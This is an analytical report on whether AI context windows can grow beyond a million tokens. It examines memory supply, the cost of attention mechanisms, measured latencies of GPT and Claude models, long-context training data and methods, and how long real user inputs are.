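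Rubin Ultra, the next design, is more uncertain. The 147-terabyte figure is based on a rack of 144 processors with a terabyte each. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cited the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which attributed the reported delay to problems with a circuit board in the rack. Nvidia answered that its roadmap was intact, but didn't say whether the rack was late.

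A month later, Nvidia was reported to be testing versions with only 192 or 256 gigabytes per processor because it feared it couldn't buy enough HBM. Some versions also used an older type of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. If a rack still held 144 of these processors, it would have 28 or 37 terabytes of memory, at most a quarter of the announced figure.

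The most recent report describes a milder cut. HBM is made of stacked memory chips, and Nvidia is moving from stacks of 12 to stacks of 8, according to Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. A shorter stack holds a third less but can be read just as fast. Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水* ("Nvidia's Rubin Ultra shrinks") cites SemiAnalysis's explanation that companies running AI models now care more about bandwidth per dollar than about capacity. That supports Pope's view that bandwidth is the tighter limit. The cut also suggests that forecasts based on 147 terabytes per rack are too optimistic, at least for 2027 and 2028.

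### The memory shortage

These cuts come from a shortage that began before the plateau forecasts of early 2026. In February, AI Central reported that the market researcher TrendForce projected AI data centers would take 70% of high-end memory production in 2026. Memory prices had risen by about half in the last quarter of 2025, and Micron, one of the three companies that make about 90% of the world's memory chips, had already sold its whole output for 2026. HBM worsens the shortage because making one bit of it uses the factory capacity for three bits of ordinary memory.

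The memory shortage was getting worse in August and casting doubt on supplies for 2027, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026). Cloud companies might need more processors for the same large model if each has less memory. Latent.Space bet against longer windows because of the shortage, and it has been right about supply so far.

But a shortage of memory also gives developers a reason to shrink the cache, and they may use the memory they save for something other than a longer window. DeepSeek's models suggest that memory restricted window length more below a million tokens than it does now. V3.2 had a window of 128,000 tokens. V4 needed about a tenth as much cache per token, and DeepSeek raised the window to a million, saying that the new design made this length practical. V4.1-Flash then cut the cache to a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a window of 4 million tokens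 would have taken no more HBM than V4-Flash used for a million. DeepSeek kept the window at a million and used the savings to make the model cheaper to run.

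## Whether cheaper attention lifts the cost limit

More efficient attention can make the time to read a prompt grow almost in proportion to its length, and at least one leading model seems to use it already. When a long prompt doubles in length, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 takes about twice as long to start answering, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models take more than twice as long. Yet both companies' windows stop at about a million tokens. So the quadratic growth of attention, which Understanding AI treats as the basic obstacle to longer windows, probably isn't what limits Sonnet's window.

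### Why long prompts take disproportionate work

With full attention, the model compares the first token with one token (itself), the second with two, and so on. Reading a prompt of n tokens takes

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 ≈ n²/2

comparisons for each head in each layer. That is 500 billion for a million tokens and 50 trillion for 10 million. During decode, each new token needs only n comparisons, so the work per output token grows in proportion to the length.

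The rest of the work in prefill, mainly multiplying each token's numbers by the model's weights, also grows in proportion to the length. At short lengths it hides the quadratic part. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers with 128 heads each and 128 numbers per head, shows where the two meet. Scoring a key and adding its value takes about 4 operations per number, and the weights take about 2 operations each:

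attention work for token i = 4 × 126 × 128 × 128 × i ≈ 8.3 million × i

weight work per token = 2 × 405 billion = 810 billion

In Llama, attention takes as much work as everything else for the token at position 98,000. Over a whole prompt, the two are equal at about 196,000 tokens, because the average token has only half the prompt before it. If Llama accepted a million tokens, attention would take 5 times as much work as everything else, and at 10 million it would take 51 times as much.

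### Looking at less of the text

The simplest way to reduce computation is sliding-window attention, in which the model compares each token only with the most recent ones. With a window of 128 tokens, a million-token prompt needs about 128 million comparisons per head, or 3,900 times fewer than with full attention. But information from older tokens can move forward only one window per layer, so 40 such layers would reach back about 5,000 tokens. Developers therefore combine this design with others. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, keeps full attention in 18 of its 36 layers.

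Linear attention keeps a running summary of the whole text. In its basic form, it drops the exponential from the attention formula, which allows the sum to be rearranged:

output = Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The sum in brackets is a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The model updates it with each token and never has to go back to the earlier ones, so every token takes the same amount of computation.

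The drawback is limited memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a matrix of about 128 by 128 numbers per head, which can hold roughly 128 separate associations before they start to interfere with one another. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) tested small models and found that as sequences grew, the share that fixed-memory models could recall fell toward zero, while a transformer's share held steady.

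Hybrid models limit this loss by keeping some full-attention layers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 have about three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. In the *Impossibility Triangle* experiments, one full-attention layer out of four restored most of the recall and two restored all of it, though the sequences were only 32 tokens long.

Researchers disagree about what extra full-attention layers do in larger models. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) argues that they preserve retrieval and that it matters which layers a developer keeps. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) found that an even split between full-attention and cheaper layers improved reasoning but weakened long-text retrieval, and Kwai settled on three cheaper layers for each full-attention layer. The results may differ because Kwai's cheaper layers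 store summaries of passages instead of one fixed matrix.

A hybrid's recall can also be fragile because it depends on only a few layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that training a hybrid to reason step by step can break its recall of distant text.

Hybrids reduce attention work, but it still grows quadratically with prompt length. With full attention in a quarter of the layers, a model can read a prompt twice as long for the same attention work. At 10 million tokens, those layers still do 25 times as much work as a model with full attention in every layer would do at 1 million. They also limit decoding speed. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that at long lengths the remaining full-attention layers take up most of the time needed to write each token.

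Savings can also be wrongly credited to the layer mix. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 gigabytes of cache at a million tokens, 107 times less than a model of the same size with ordinary full attention in every layer. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a growing cache, which explains a factor of about 4. The remaining factor of 27 comes from compressing what those layers store, and that figure depends on two dimensions that the paper had to assume.

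### Searching before reading

Sparse attention limits which earlier tokens each token attends to. A small component called an indexer, which uses little compute, scores all the earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to those with the highest scores. Unlike a sliding window or a fixed-size matrix, this keeps every part of the text available to the model.

DeepSeek combines this with merging neighboring tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 with a million tokens of context, even though it uses more weights for each token. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much as V3.2.

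Sparse attention can't guarantee that the model reads the right passage, because the model skips any token the indexer scores too low. Its computation also still grows quadratically with context length, because the indexer compares every token with all the earlier ones. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) reports that indexing takes 60–90% of the time in sparse-attention layers near a million tokens. Several layers can share one search to reduce this work. Latent.Space reported that a method called IndexCache, which removes 75% of the indexers, made prefill 1.8 times as fast at 200,000 tokens in an experimental model.

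Lufkin and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra propose searching a tree instead. Their deepest version has six levels, and each summary covers four entries on the level below, so a summary at the top covers 4⁶ = 4,096 tokens. The model scores the top summaries, opens the most promising ones and repeats this on each level down. It can skip thousands of tokens after one comparison, so the work of searching no longer has to grow with the square of the length.

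They added the tree to an existing Qwen model with 35 billion weights and trained only the search component. The converted model matched the original to within noise on reasoning and coding. On RULER, a set of 13 artificial long-text tasks, it scored 93.3%, compared with the original's 96.0%, while reading only 1–6% of the cache.

But errors build up from level to level. If the search keeps 95% of the relevant material at each step, six steps keep about 74% (0.95⁶). When the researchers lowered the setting to 70%, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell to 44%, compared with 93.1% for the original.

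Lufkin and colleagues calculate that their method would become faster than a rival sparse design at about half a million tokens and be more than 50 times as fast at a billion. They estimated these speeds with a model of chip performance, and they tested quality only up to 256,000 tokens. The method also doesn't shrink the KV cache. A passage that isn't used for one token may matter for a later one, so the provider has to keep the whole cache.

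Their measurements also suggest that artificial tests overstate how well sparse attention works. They split inputs of about 64,000 tokens into chunks of 16 and counted how many chunks it took to cover 90% of the original model's attention. The median was 2.3% of the chunks on RULER, 11.7% on software tasks and 15% on novels. A model that reads very little of its input could therefore do well on RULER and still miss much of what matters in a real codebase.

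### Epoch AI's timing of GPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the attention designs of their leading models, but the time a model takes to read a prompt gives some evidence. Epoch AI sent 262 requests to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, with prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each prompt contained text from Project Gutenberg books and an instruction to answer only "OK". Reasoning was off, so at long lengths the wait for the first token was mostly time spent reading the prompt (prefill). A new 16-digit number near the start of each prompt stopped the provider from reusing cached work on the text after it.

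Epoch AI shuffled the order of the lengths so that a busy spell wouldn't affect only the long prompts. It then fitted the times, in seconds, to

time to first token = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The fixed delay is α, β measures the work that grows in proportion to length, and γ measures the quadratic part. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves:

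| Model | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ | 50,000 tokens | 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 0.9 s | 11.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 1.2 s | 18.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 1.1 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 2.8 s | 20.2 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, added later | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.6 to 16.2 | 2.5 s | 27.3 s |

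Both GPT-5.6 curves bend upward, and two other ways of handling the noise gave similar results. Sonnet's curve is close to a straight line. Opus's looks straight too, but its times varied so much that its quadratic part could be as large as Terra's (the interval includes Terra's value of 8.03).

Sonnet's straight line is good evidence, but not proof, that it uses a more efficient form of attention. Epoch AI measured time, not computation, and a provider could hide some of the extra computation by using more chips for longer prompts. The line also doesn't show which of the more efficient designs Anthropic might be using.

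OpenAI's quadratic part isn't fixed either. GPT-6 Sol behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol, with a γ of 11.7, but γ fell by 59% to 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer model took a second longer on prompts of 50,000 tokens and 2.3 seconds less on prompts of 850,000. A change in the attention design would produce that pattern, but a change in how OpenAI runs the model might too.

The two companies' prices differ in the same way. When a GPT-5.6 request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of input and cached input and charges 1.5 times as much for output. Anthropic charges the same rate per token at any length. Epoch AI warns that prices don't necessarily follow costs, but OpenAI's increase is roughly in line with the timings, since Terra spends about twice as long per token on a 900,000-token prompt as on a 100,000-token one, leaving out the fixed delay.

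Within today's context windows, the quadratic part of the work does little harm to users. Terra and Sonnet take almost the same time at 850,000 tokens, because Terra is faster at the part that grows in proportion to input length. Terra becomes slower than Sonnet only above about 900,000 tokens.

### What the curves imply at 10 million tokens

The gap becomes large if the curves continue. For Terra,

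0.65 + 5.54 × 10 + 8.03 × 10² ≈ 859 seconds

or about 14 minutes. Epoch AI used straight-line fits for the Claude models, and Sonnet's gives about 130 seconds, a little over 2 minutes:

| Model | 1 million tokens | 4 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 s | 2.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 s | 3.6 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 s | 4.5 minutes | 23 minutes |
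| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 s | 2.1 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 s | 52 s | 2.2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 s | 1.5 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

Epoch AI calls its extrapolation a stress test, not a latency forecast. The longest prompts it measured had 900,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the length in the last column. A company selling a 10-million-token window would probably also change the model or the way it runs. Curvature too slight to detect below a million tokens would matter at 10 million. For example, if Sonnet's γ were at the top of its interval, the model's time would roughly double to 4 minutes.

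The 14 minutes also applies only to an entirely new prompt. An agent builds up its history gradually, and the provider can cache what the model has already read. With 10 million tokens in its window, Terra would need about 1.7 seconds to read another 10,000, compared with 0.13 seconds for Sonnet. Users might hardly notice 1.7 seconds between steps. But the provider would still have to do all the computing over the course of the job, and Epoch AI concludes that the growth in computing would make such long contexts much less practical to serve.

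In OpenAI's models, the quadratic term matters at shorter lengths than Reiner Pope suggested when he told Dwarkesh that it hardly matters below millions of tokens. In Terra's fit, it accounts for 28% of the reading time at 272,000 tokens, where the higher price begins. It reaches half at about 0.7 million tokens, compared with 1.1 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 million for GPT-6 Astra. Pope's claim fits Sonnet better, since Sonnet shows no measurable quadratic term anywhere in its window.

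The mistake hardly affects Pope's main argument, which is about reading the KV cache from memory during decode. But it means that a company with OpenAI's curves must reduce two costs before it can sell much longer windows, while Anthropic may have largely dealt with one of them for Sonnet.

### Two specialist models

Small companies have released models with longer windows than the leading companies have. Refiant, a startup that works on AI model efficiency, launched its Protea models in July with windows of up to 10 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). Two later models, Fern and SubQ Savant, give some evidence about cost and quality.

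The startup Mirendil announced Fern 0.1 in October 2026, also with a window of 10 million tokens. 杨 (2026) reports in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* ("Mirendil launches its first large model, Fern 0.1") that this is enough for nearly 500,000 lines of code or several days of an agent's work. Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher working with AI agents trained the underlying model in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. A leading laboratory could easily afford that, so the cost of building such a model can't be deterring it.

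Mirendil published little about Fern's quality at launch. 杨 reports that it used RULER for a basic check of long inputs and said full results would follow. A window that long is most useful for tracing connections through a large codebase, and a basic check on artificial tasks can't show how reliably Fern does that. In mid-November access to Fern was still "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026), so most customers couldn't test it.

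SubQ Savant is a more direct test of attention that needs less computation. The startup Subquadratic released it on December 2 with a window of 4 million tokens and a form of sparse attention in which the computation for both the search and the reading grows in proportion to length. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a time to first token of 10.28 seconds for a million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million. The time therefore grows nearly in proportion to length, rising 4.4 times when the length rises 4 times. At 4 million tokens, full attention would need 575 times as many operations per attention layer as SubQ Savant's sparse attention.

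Savant is modestly faster than Sonnet 5. If the trends continued to 4 million tokens, Sonnet's straight line would reach 52 seconds and Terra's curve would reach two and a half minutes.

Subquadratic also says that Savant costs about as much to use as Anthropic's cheap Haiku models, and less on long inputs. A young company may sell below cost to attract customers, but the timings make a low running cost plausible.

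Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, so it keeps most of its accuracy on artificial tasks. Its other results put it a little below Anthropic's mid-priced model in most areas:

| Test | SubQ Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR, reasoning across documents | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
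| Fin-RATE, financial analysis | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 46.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, scientific questions | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

These are good scores if Savant is as cheap as Subquadratic says, and they make it unlikely that sparse attention ruins general ability. But they are weak evidence of how well Savant handles hard reasoning at 4 million tokens, because the other models in the table can't accept inputs that long. LongBench v2 comes closer to testing this, since it measures understanding and reasoning over inputs of up to 2 million tokens. Savant scored 68% on it, but Subquadratic gives no competitor's score.

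Subquadratic's earlier claims are a reason for some caution. In May, it said its research model worked on up to 12 million tokens and scored 83 on the retrieval test MRCR v2. The version it prepared for customers had a window of a million tokens and scored 65.9 when a third party checked it. Magic made a similar claim for its LTM-2-mini model. According to an announcement quoted by Willison, the model's method was about 1,000 times cheaper per output token than Llama's attention at 100 million tokens. LTM-2-mini never reached customers, but developers can already try Savant.

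### Whether the leading laboratories have followed

The leading laboratories seem to be adopting cheaper attention without using it to lengthen their context windows. Sonnet's latency suggests that Anthropic uses a cheaper design, and OpenAI may have moved toward one with GPT-6.1 Sol. The change is clear in published designs. Epoch AI notes that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash use sparse attention even in the layers where earlier hybrids kept full attention.

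One reason the leading windows haven't grown may be that very long inputs are expensive even when cost rises only in proportion to length. In Epoch AI's example, a call to Claude Opus 5 with 1,000 new tokens, a 1,000-token answer and 100,000 tokens of cached history costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 tokens of history, the same call costs 48 cents. At the same rate of 50 cents per million cached tokens, 10 million tokens of history alone would cost $5 per call, so an agent that made 200 calls would spend $1,000, mostly on text it had already read.

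## Whether models can be trained to use longer inputs

Teaching a model to accept a million tokens takes fairly little training. NVIDIA, which publishes the training recipes of its open Nemotron models, does this with a few tens of billions of tokens at the end of a training run that covers trillions. Teaching a model to connect distant parts of a long text is harder, because few documents require it and long practice tasks are slow and expensive.

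### Training length and serving length

A model's training length is the longest text it trained on, and its serving length is the longest input its developer accepts from customers. A developer can set the serving length above the training length. Amodei told Patel that this may lower quality, but that the result is better than nothing and a company might still offer it. A model with a million-token window may therefore not have trained on texts that long.

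One cause of the fall is the way models keep track of word order. Most transformers use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A model trained only on 8,000-token texts never learned how to handle a distance of 500,000 tokens. Developers usually slow the rotation and then continue training on longer texts.

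RoPE can't fully explain why models do worse on longer inputs, because NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models don't use it and they still get worse. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the model scored 74.5 on RULER's artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens, 66.0 at 512,000 and 54.2 at a million. Doubling the input from 512,000 tokens to a million, which is beyond the training length, lowered the score by about 12 points, twice as much as the previous doubling.

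A later model gives clearer evidence for Amodei's account. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super to handle a million tokens, then trained it on 65 billion tokens of software-engineering data in sequences of 256,000 tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that this improved its programming but left it with a RULER score of only 33.5 at a million tokens. Training on another 9 billion tokens at the full length raised the score to 81.0. The model's design hadn't changed, so the difference came from training. The skill is also easy to lose, which might explain some of the drops in long-text scores from one version of a model to the next.

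### What the extra training costs

*Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that lengthening a model's window takes little extra training. Fu and colleagues started with Llama 2 models, which Meta had trained on inputs of 4,000 tokens. After training on another 500 million to 5 billion tokens, the models could find a planted sentence anywhere in a text of 128,000 tokens. Earlier projects had used 400 billion tokens or more. Fu and colleagues suggested that models learn most of this skill in ordinary training and that the extra stage only unlocks it.

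But finding one sentence is an easy test. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) repeated the recipe on a Llama 3 model in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*. The resulting model found the sentence every time but scored only 23.1 at ranking documents by relevance, compared with 37.0 for Meta's own long-context version. They then trained ProLong-8B on 40 billion tokens, and it beat Meta's version on most long-text tasks with 5% as much long-context training. They also found that training on sequences longer than the test inputs improved the results.

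NVIDIA's recipes extend the same approach to a million tokens. The figures below come from Gao and colleagues, from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and, for Llama 3, from *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026):

| Model | Extra training for long inputs (tokens) | Sequence lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | about 800 billion | up to 128,000 |
| ProLong-8B | 40 billion | 64,000, then 512,000 |
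| Nemotron 3 Nano | 121 billion | 512,000 and 4,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 51 billion | 1 million, then 1 million and 4,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 33 billion | 1 million (92%) and 4,000 (8%) |

The training data includes short sequences to protect the models' other abilities. Training Nano only on long sequences slightly lowered its scores on short tasks, and Super became slightly worse at mathematics. Gao and colleagues got their best results on long texts with a mix of 60% long data and 40% short.

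Patel was right that longer sequences mean fewer examples for the same amount of computing. The earlier figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply that full attention at a million tokens takes about 5 times as much computing as everything else, so each training token takes about 6 times as much as in short text. Ultra's 33 billion tokens would then require as much computing as 200 billion tokens of short text, or about 1% of the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3's main training. At 10 million tokens, the same stage would require as much as 1.7 trillion tokens of short text, or 11%, and would contain only about 3,300 sequences.

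An extra 11% of computing is a lot for one feature, but a leading laboratory could supply it, and more efficient attention would reduce it. Amodei said elsewhere in the interview that only inference, running the finished model, blocks long context. The public recipes support that view as far as the computing needed for training is concerned.

### How rare long documents are

Most text is short. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) measured a collection that includes patents, court filings and government publications. Its documents are longer than those in most collections from the internet, but the median was only 1,855 tokens, and about one document in 40 had 32,000 or more. In SlimPajama, a public training set of 627 billion tokens, *M+* (2025) counted 11.2 million documents with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but only 98,097 with 128,000 or more. Two-thirds of the longest ones were books.

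A large company has far more long documents. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched a quarter of the documents in Tencent's training collection and kept 3 million with at least 128,000 tokens each. Those contain at least 380 billion tokens, more than ten times what Ultra's long-context stage used. Judged by length alone, a company of that size has no serious shortage of documents with at least 128,000 tokens.

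None of these counts extends to a million tokens. By Google's measure, a million tokens is eight novels, so very few single works are that long. Large software projects are the main exception. Gao and colleagues joined all the files of each project into one document and got 99 billion tokens in documents of 64,000 tokens or more, three times as many as in books.

A model also learns little about using long inputs from a long document whose parts are unrelated. A volume of short stories may be 200,000 tokens long, but a model can predict each story without having read the others. *Long Context is Not Long at All* (2024) selected the half of a long-text collection with the strongest links between distant passages. Models trained on that half did better than models trained on a random half.

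Jia and colleagues tested several ways of selecting such documents on a small model with 3 billion weights. In the best method, a scoring model predicts each token twice, once with a long stretch of preceding text and once with a short one. The method keeps a document if more than 5% of its tokens become much easier to predict with the long stretch. Choosing documents by general quality, or asking a language model to judge them, did no better than picking at random.

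The best method raised accuracy at looking up stored values in inputs of 128,000 tokens from 62.8% to 83.5%. The selected documents didn't consistently help the model combine information from many places or follow a value through a series of changes. So even the best natural documents seem mainly to teach retrieval, which the leading models already do well.

### Synthetic data and agent transcripts

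The simplest way to make long training texts is to join short ones, but *EntropyLong* (2025) warns that this may not create real links between them. Its method finds places where the model's predictions of the next word are uncertain, and adds other text only if it reduces that uncertainty. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that pad existing exercises with filler.

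Jia and colleagues found that training on natural long documents gave scores about 3 points higher than training on joined short ones at 128,000 tokens. The gap is small, and they note that Microsoft found joined text sufficient when it trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 at 256,000 tokens.

Agent transcripts are a more promising source of training data. They are long, agents produce them in large numbers, and a late step often depends on something the agent read much earlier. But developers usually train the model to predict only the agent's own words and actions, not the tool results, and most actions depend on the latest result. The model therefore learns mainly to choose the next step from that result, and much of the transcripts' value for teaching it to use long inputs is lost.

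Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, made training exercises from 10,802 agent transcripts. They collected the web pages, code files or database tables an agent had consulted, shuffled them and added some irrelevant ones. The model had to answer the agent's original question from this material, without tools. This training raised the scores of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights from 50.2 to 68.3 on MRCR and from 69.9 to 77.5 on GraphWalks, about level with a Qwen model almost eight times its size.

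In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further by writing new questions about each transcript. Depending on the question, the model must find one of several similar search results, combine facts from several sources, or work out what a file contained after a certain edit. The researchers can check answers to the last kind by replaying the edits. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of this material, mixed with 30 billion tokens of ordinary text, in sequences of 256,000 tokens. It did better than models trained on the raw transcripts, and it also improved at agent tasks in search, tool use and programming.

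NVIDIA has adopted some of these ideas. Agent transcripts made up 10% of the software-engineering stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, and NVIDIA also generated networks in which the model had to follow links from node to node, an exercise that closely resembles GraphWalks. As such training data becomes more common, a higher score on GraphWalks or MRCR becomes weaker evidence that a model will do well on long tasks it hasn't been trained on.

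All these experiments used inputs of 256,000 tokens or fewer. Agents could in principle supply much longer transcripts. Attempts in *SWE-Marathon* averaged 27 million tokens, though most of that was the same text sent repeatedly. A developer could rejoin the parts of a long job that compaction had separated and write questions that span them. No one has published results from this kind of training beyond a million tokens.

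### Whether more context keeps lowering prediction error

A model can learn from distant text only if that text helps predict what comes next. The standard measure of prediction error is the average of −log₂ p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 found that this error kept falling in code of up to 10 million tokens. NVIDIA found the same for Nemotron 3 Nano up to a million tokens.

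NVIDIA's curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows the average error over all tokens up to each point. The opening of a text is hard to predict, so even if the error on later tokens stopped improving after 100,000 tokens, the average would keep falling as the opening became a smaller share of the text.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, avoided this problem by having models predict the same short passages with different amounts of preceding text. They used four open models and a thousand books and scientific documents of about 131,000 tokens each. The error fell with every doubling of the context, but each doubling helped less than the one before:

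gain from doubling the context from C to 2C = (1 − 2^(−η)) × K × C^(−η)

K sets the overall size of the gain, and η sets how fast it shrinks. Values of η ranged from 0.27 to 0.38, so each doubling in length gained 17–23% less than the last. If the pattern continues with an η of 0.3, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens would bring an eighth of the gain of going from 1,000 to 2,000. For code, however, the gain stayed level up to about 1,000 characters and then shrank.

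There's no sign of a length at which more text stops helping, but the returns shrink steadily. A longer context can even raise the error if the model has too little training data. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) found that the best context length for training increased with the size of the data set.

### Why better prediction need not mean better reasoning

Prediction error is averaged over every token, and very few tokens depend on hard reasoning about distant text. Suppose one token in 10,000 states a conclusion that follows from facts far apart in the text. A model that reduces the error on that token by 10 bits improves its average by only 0.001 bits. A model that gets slightly better at predicting names and style, reducing the error on every token by 0.01 bits, improves its average ten times as much without reasoning any better.

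In experiments, models that predict long text better have not always been better at tasks that use it. Nemotron 3 Nano's average prediction error kept falling up to a million tokens, while its RULER score dropped by 20 points between 128,000 and a million. Gao and colleagues found that raising the share of long texts in the training data to 100% kept improving predictions on books but clearly hurt performance on long-text tasks. Fu and colleagues trained models that had similar prediction errors but differed greatly in how well they found a planted sentence. Google's 10-million-token result therefore shows that a model can make some use of text that long, but not that it can do reliable work with it.

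### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcome of a whole task, so if success depends on a detail from hours earlier, the model gains by remembering it. Epoch AI argues that this can teach models to stay consistent over long jobs, which they often failed to do in 2025. In one test, where models ran a simulated vending-machine business, some strayed from the task and lost large sums well before their context windows were full.

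The first difficulty is sparse rewards. In GRPO, the method NVIDIA uses, the model attempts each task several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. With 16 attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^16

which is 81% if p is 10% but only 15% if p is 1%. Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, so they need more attempts just when each attempt costs more. Rewards for partial progress help, but somebody has to define what counts as progress.

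The attempts also take a lot of time. To train Nemotron 3.5 Super's agent skills, NVIDIA ran 64 tasks with 16 attempts each for every update of the weights, and allowed up to two hours per attempt. One update could therefore take 2,048 hours of agent work. With a two-day limit, it could take about 49,000 hours.

Running attempts in parallel doesn't shorten the longest one. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast from June 2025, Noam Brown expected models to go from thinking for three minutes to three hours, three days and eventually three weeks. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need the result of one before they can design the next. A team could run up to 2,900 consecutive rounds a year with three-hour attempts, but only 17 with three-week attempts. Brown called this the strongest argument for expecting slow progress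 in AI, though he said models were also learning to do more with the same amount of thinking.

This delay applies mainly to windows that a model fills with its own work. At 100 tokens a second, a model needs almost 3 hours to write a million tokens and 28 hours to write 10 million. A customer who fills the window with existing documents waits only for prefill, which would take minutes for 10 million tokens, based on the curves Epoch AI measured. Developers can also train on short attempts and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. For example, NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Nano for inputs of up to a million tokens but limited its long-text exercises during reinforcement learning to 32,000 tokens.

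## Whether users and agents need more than a million tokens

The average request to a language model fills less than 1% of a million-token window. Coding agents use far more, but few of their sessions reach the limit, and those that do can often continue from a summary for much less money. Demand for windows beyond a million tokens therefore looks small at today's prices. It could grow, because people have used longer inputs as they became cheaper and more reliable.

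### How long inputs are in practice

The largest published study of input lengths comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the records of billions of requests, totaling more than 100 trillion tokens. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to just over 6,000 in late 2025. It a little more than doubled every year, almost as fast as context windows have grown on average since 2018.

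Programming caused most of the increase in prompt length. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while prompts for other purposes stayed short and hardly grew. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. The leading models' longest windows didn't grow in this period, so the longer prompts came from changes in how people used the models.

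The study leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also reports averages, and it is hard to tell from an average how long the longest requests are. Those requests matter most in judging whether users and agents need more than a million tokens.

Coding agents provide better evidence about long inputs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their everyday work between September 2025 and June 2026. In the median call, the model read about 119,000 tokens of history from the cache and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214.

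Most sessions were much shorter than that figure suggests. The median session had only about 16 calls, but 1% of sessions had more than 1,100. These long sessions weigh heavily in the median across calls, because a session with 1,100 calls is counted 1,100 times.

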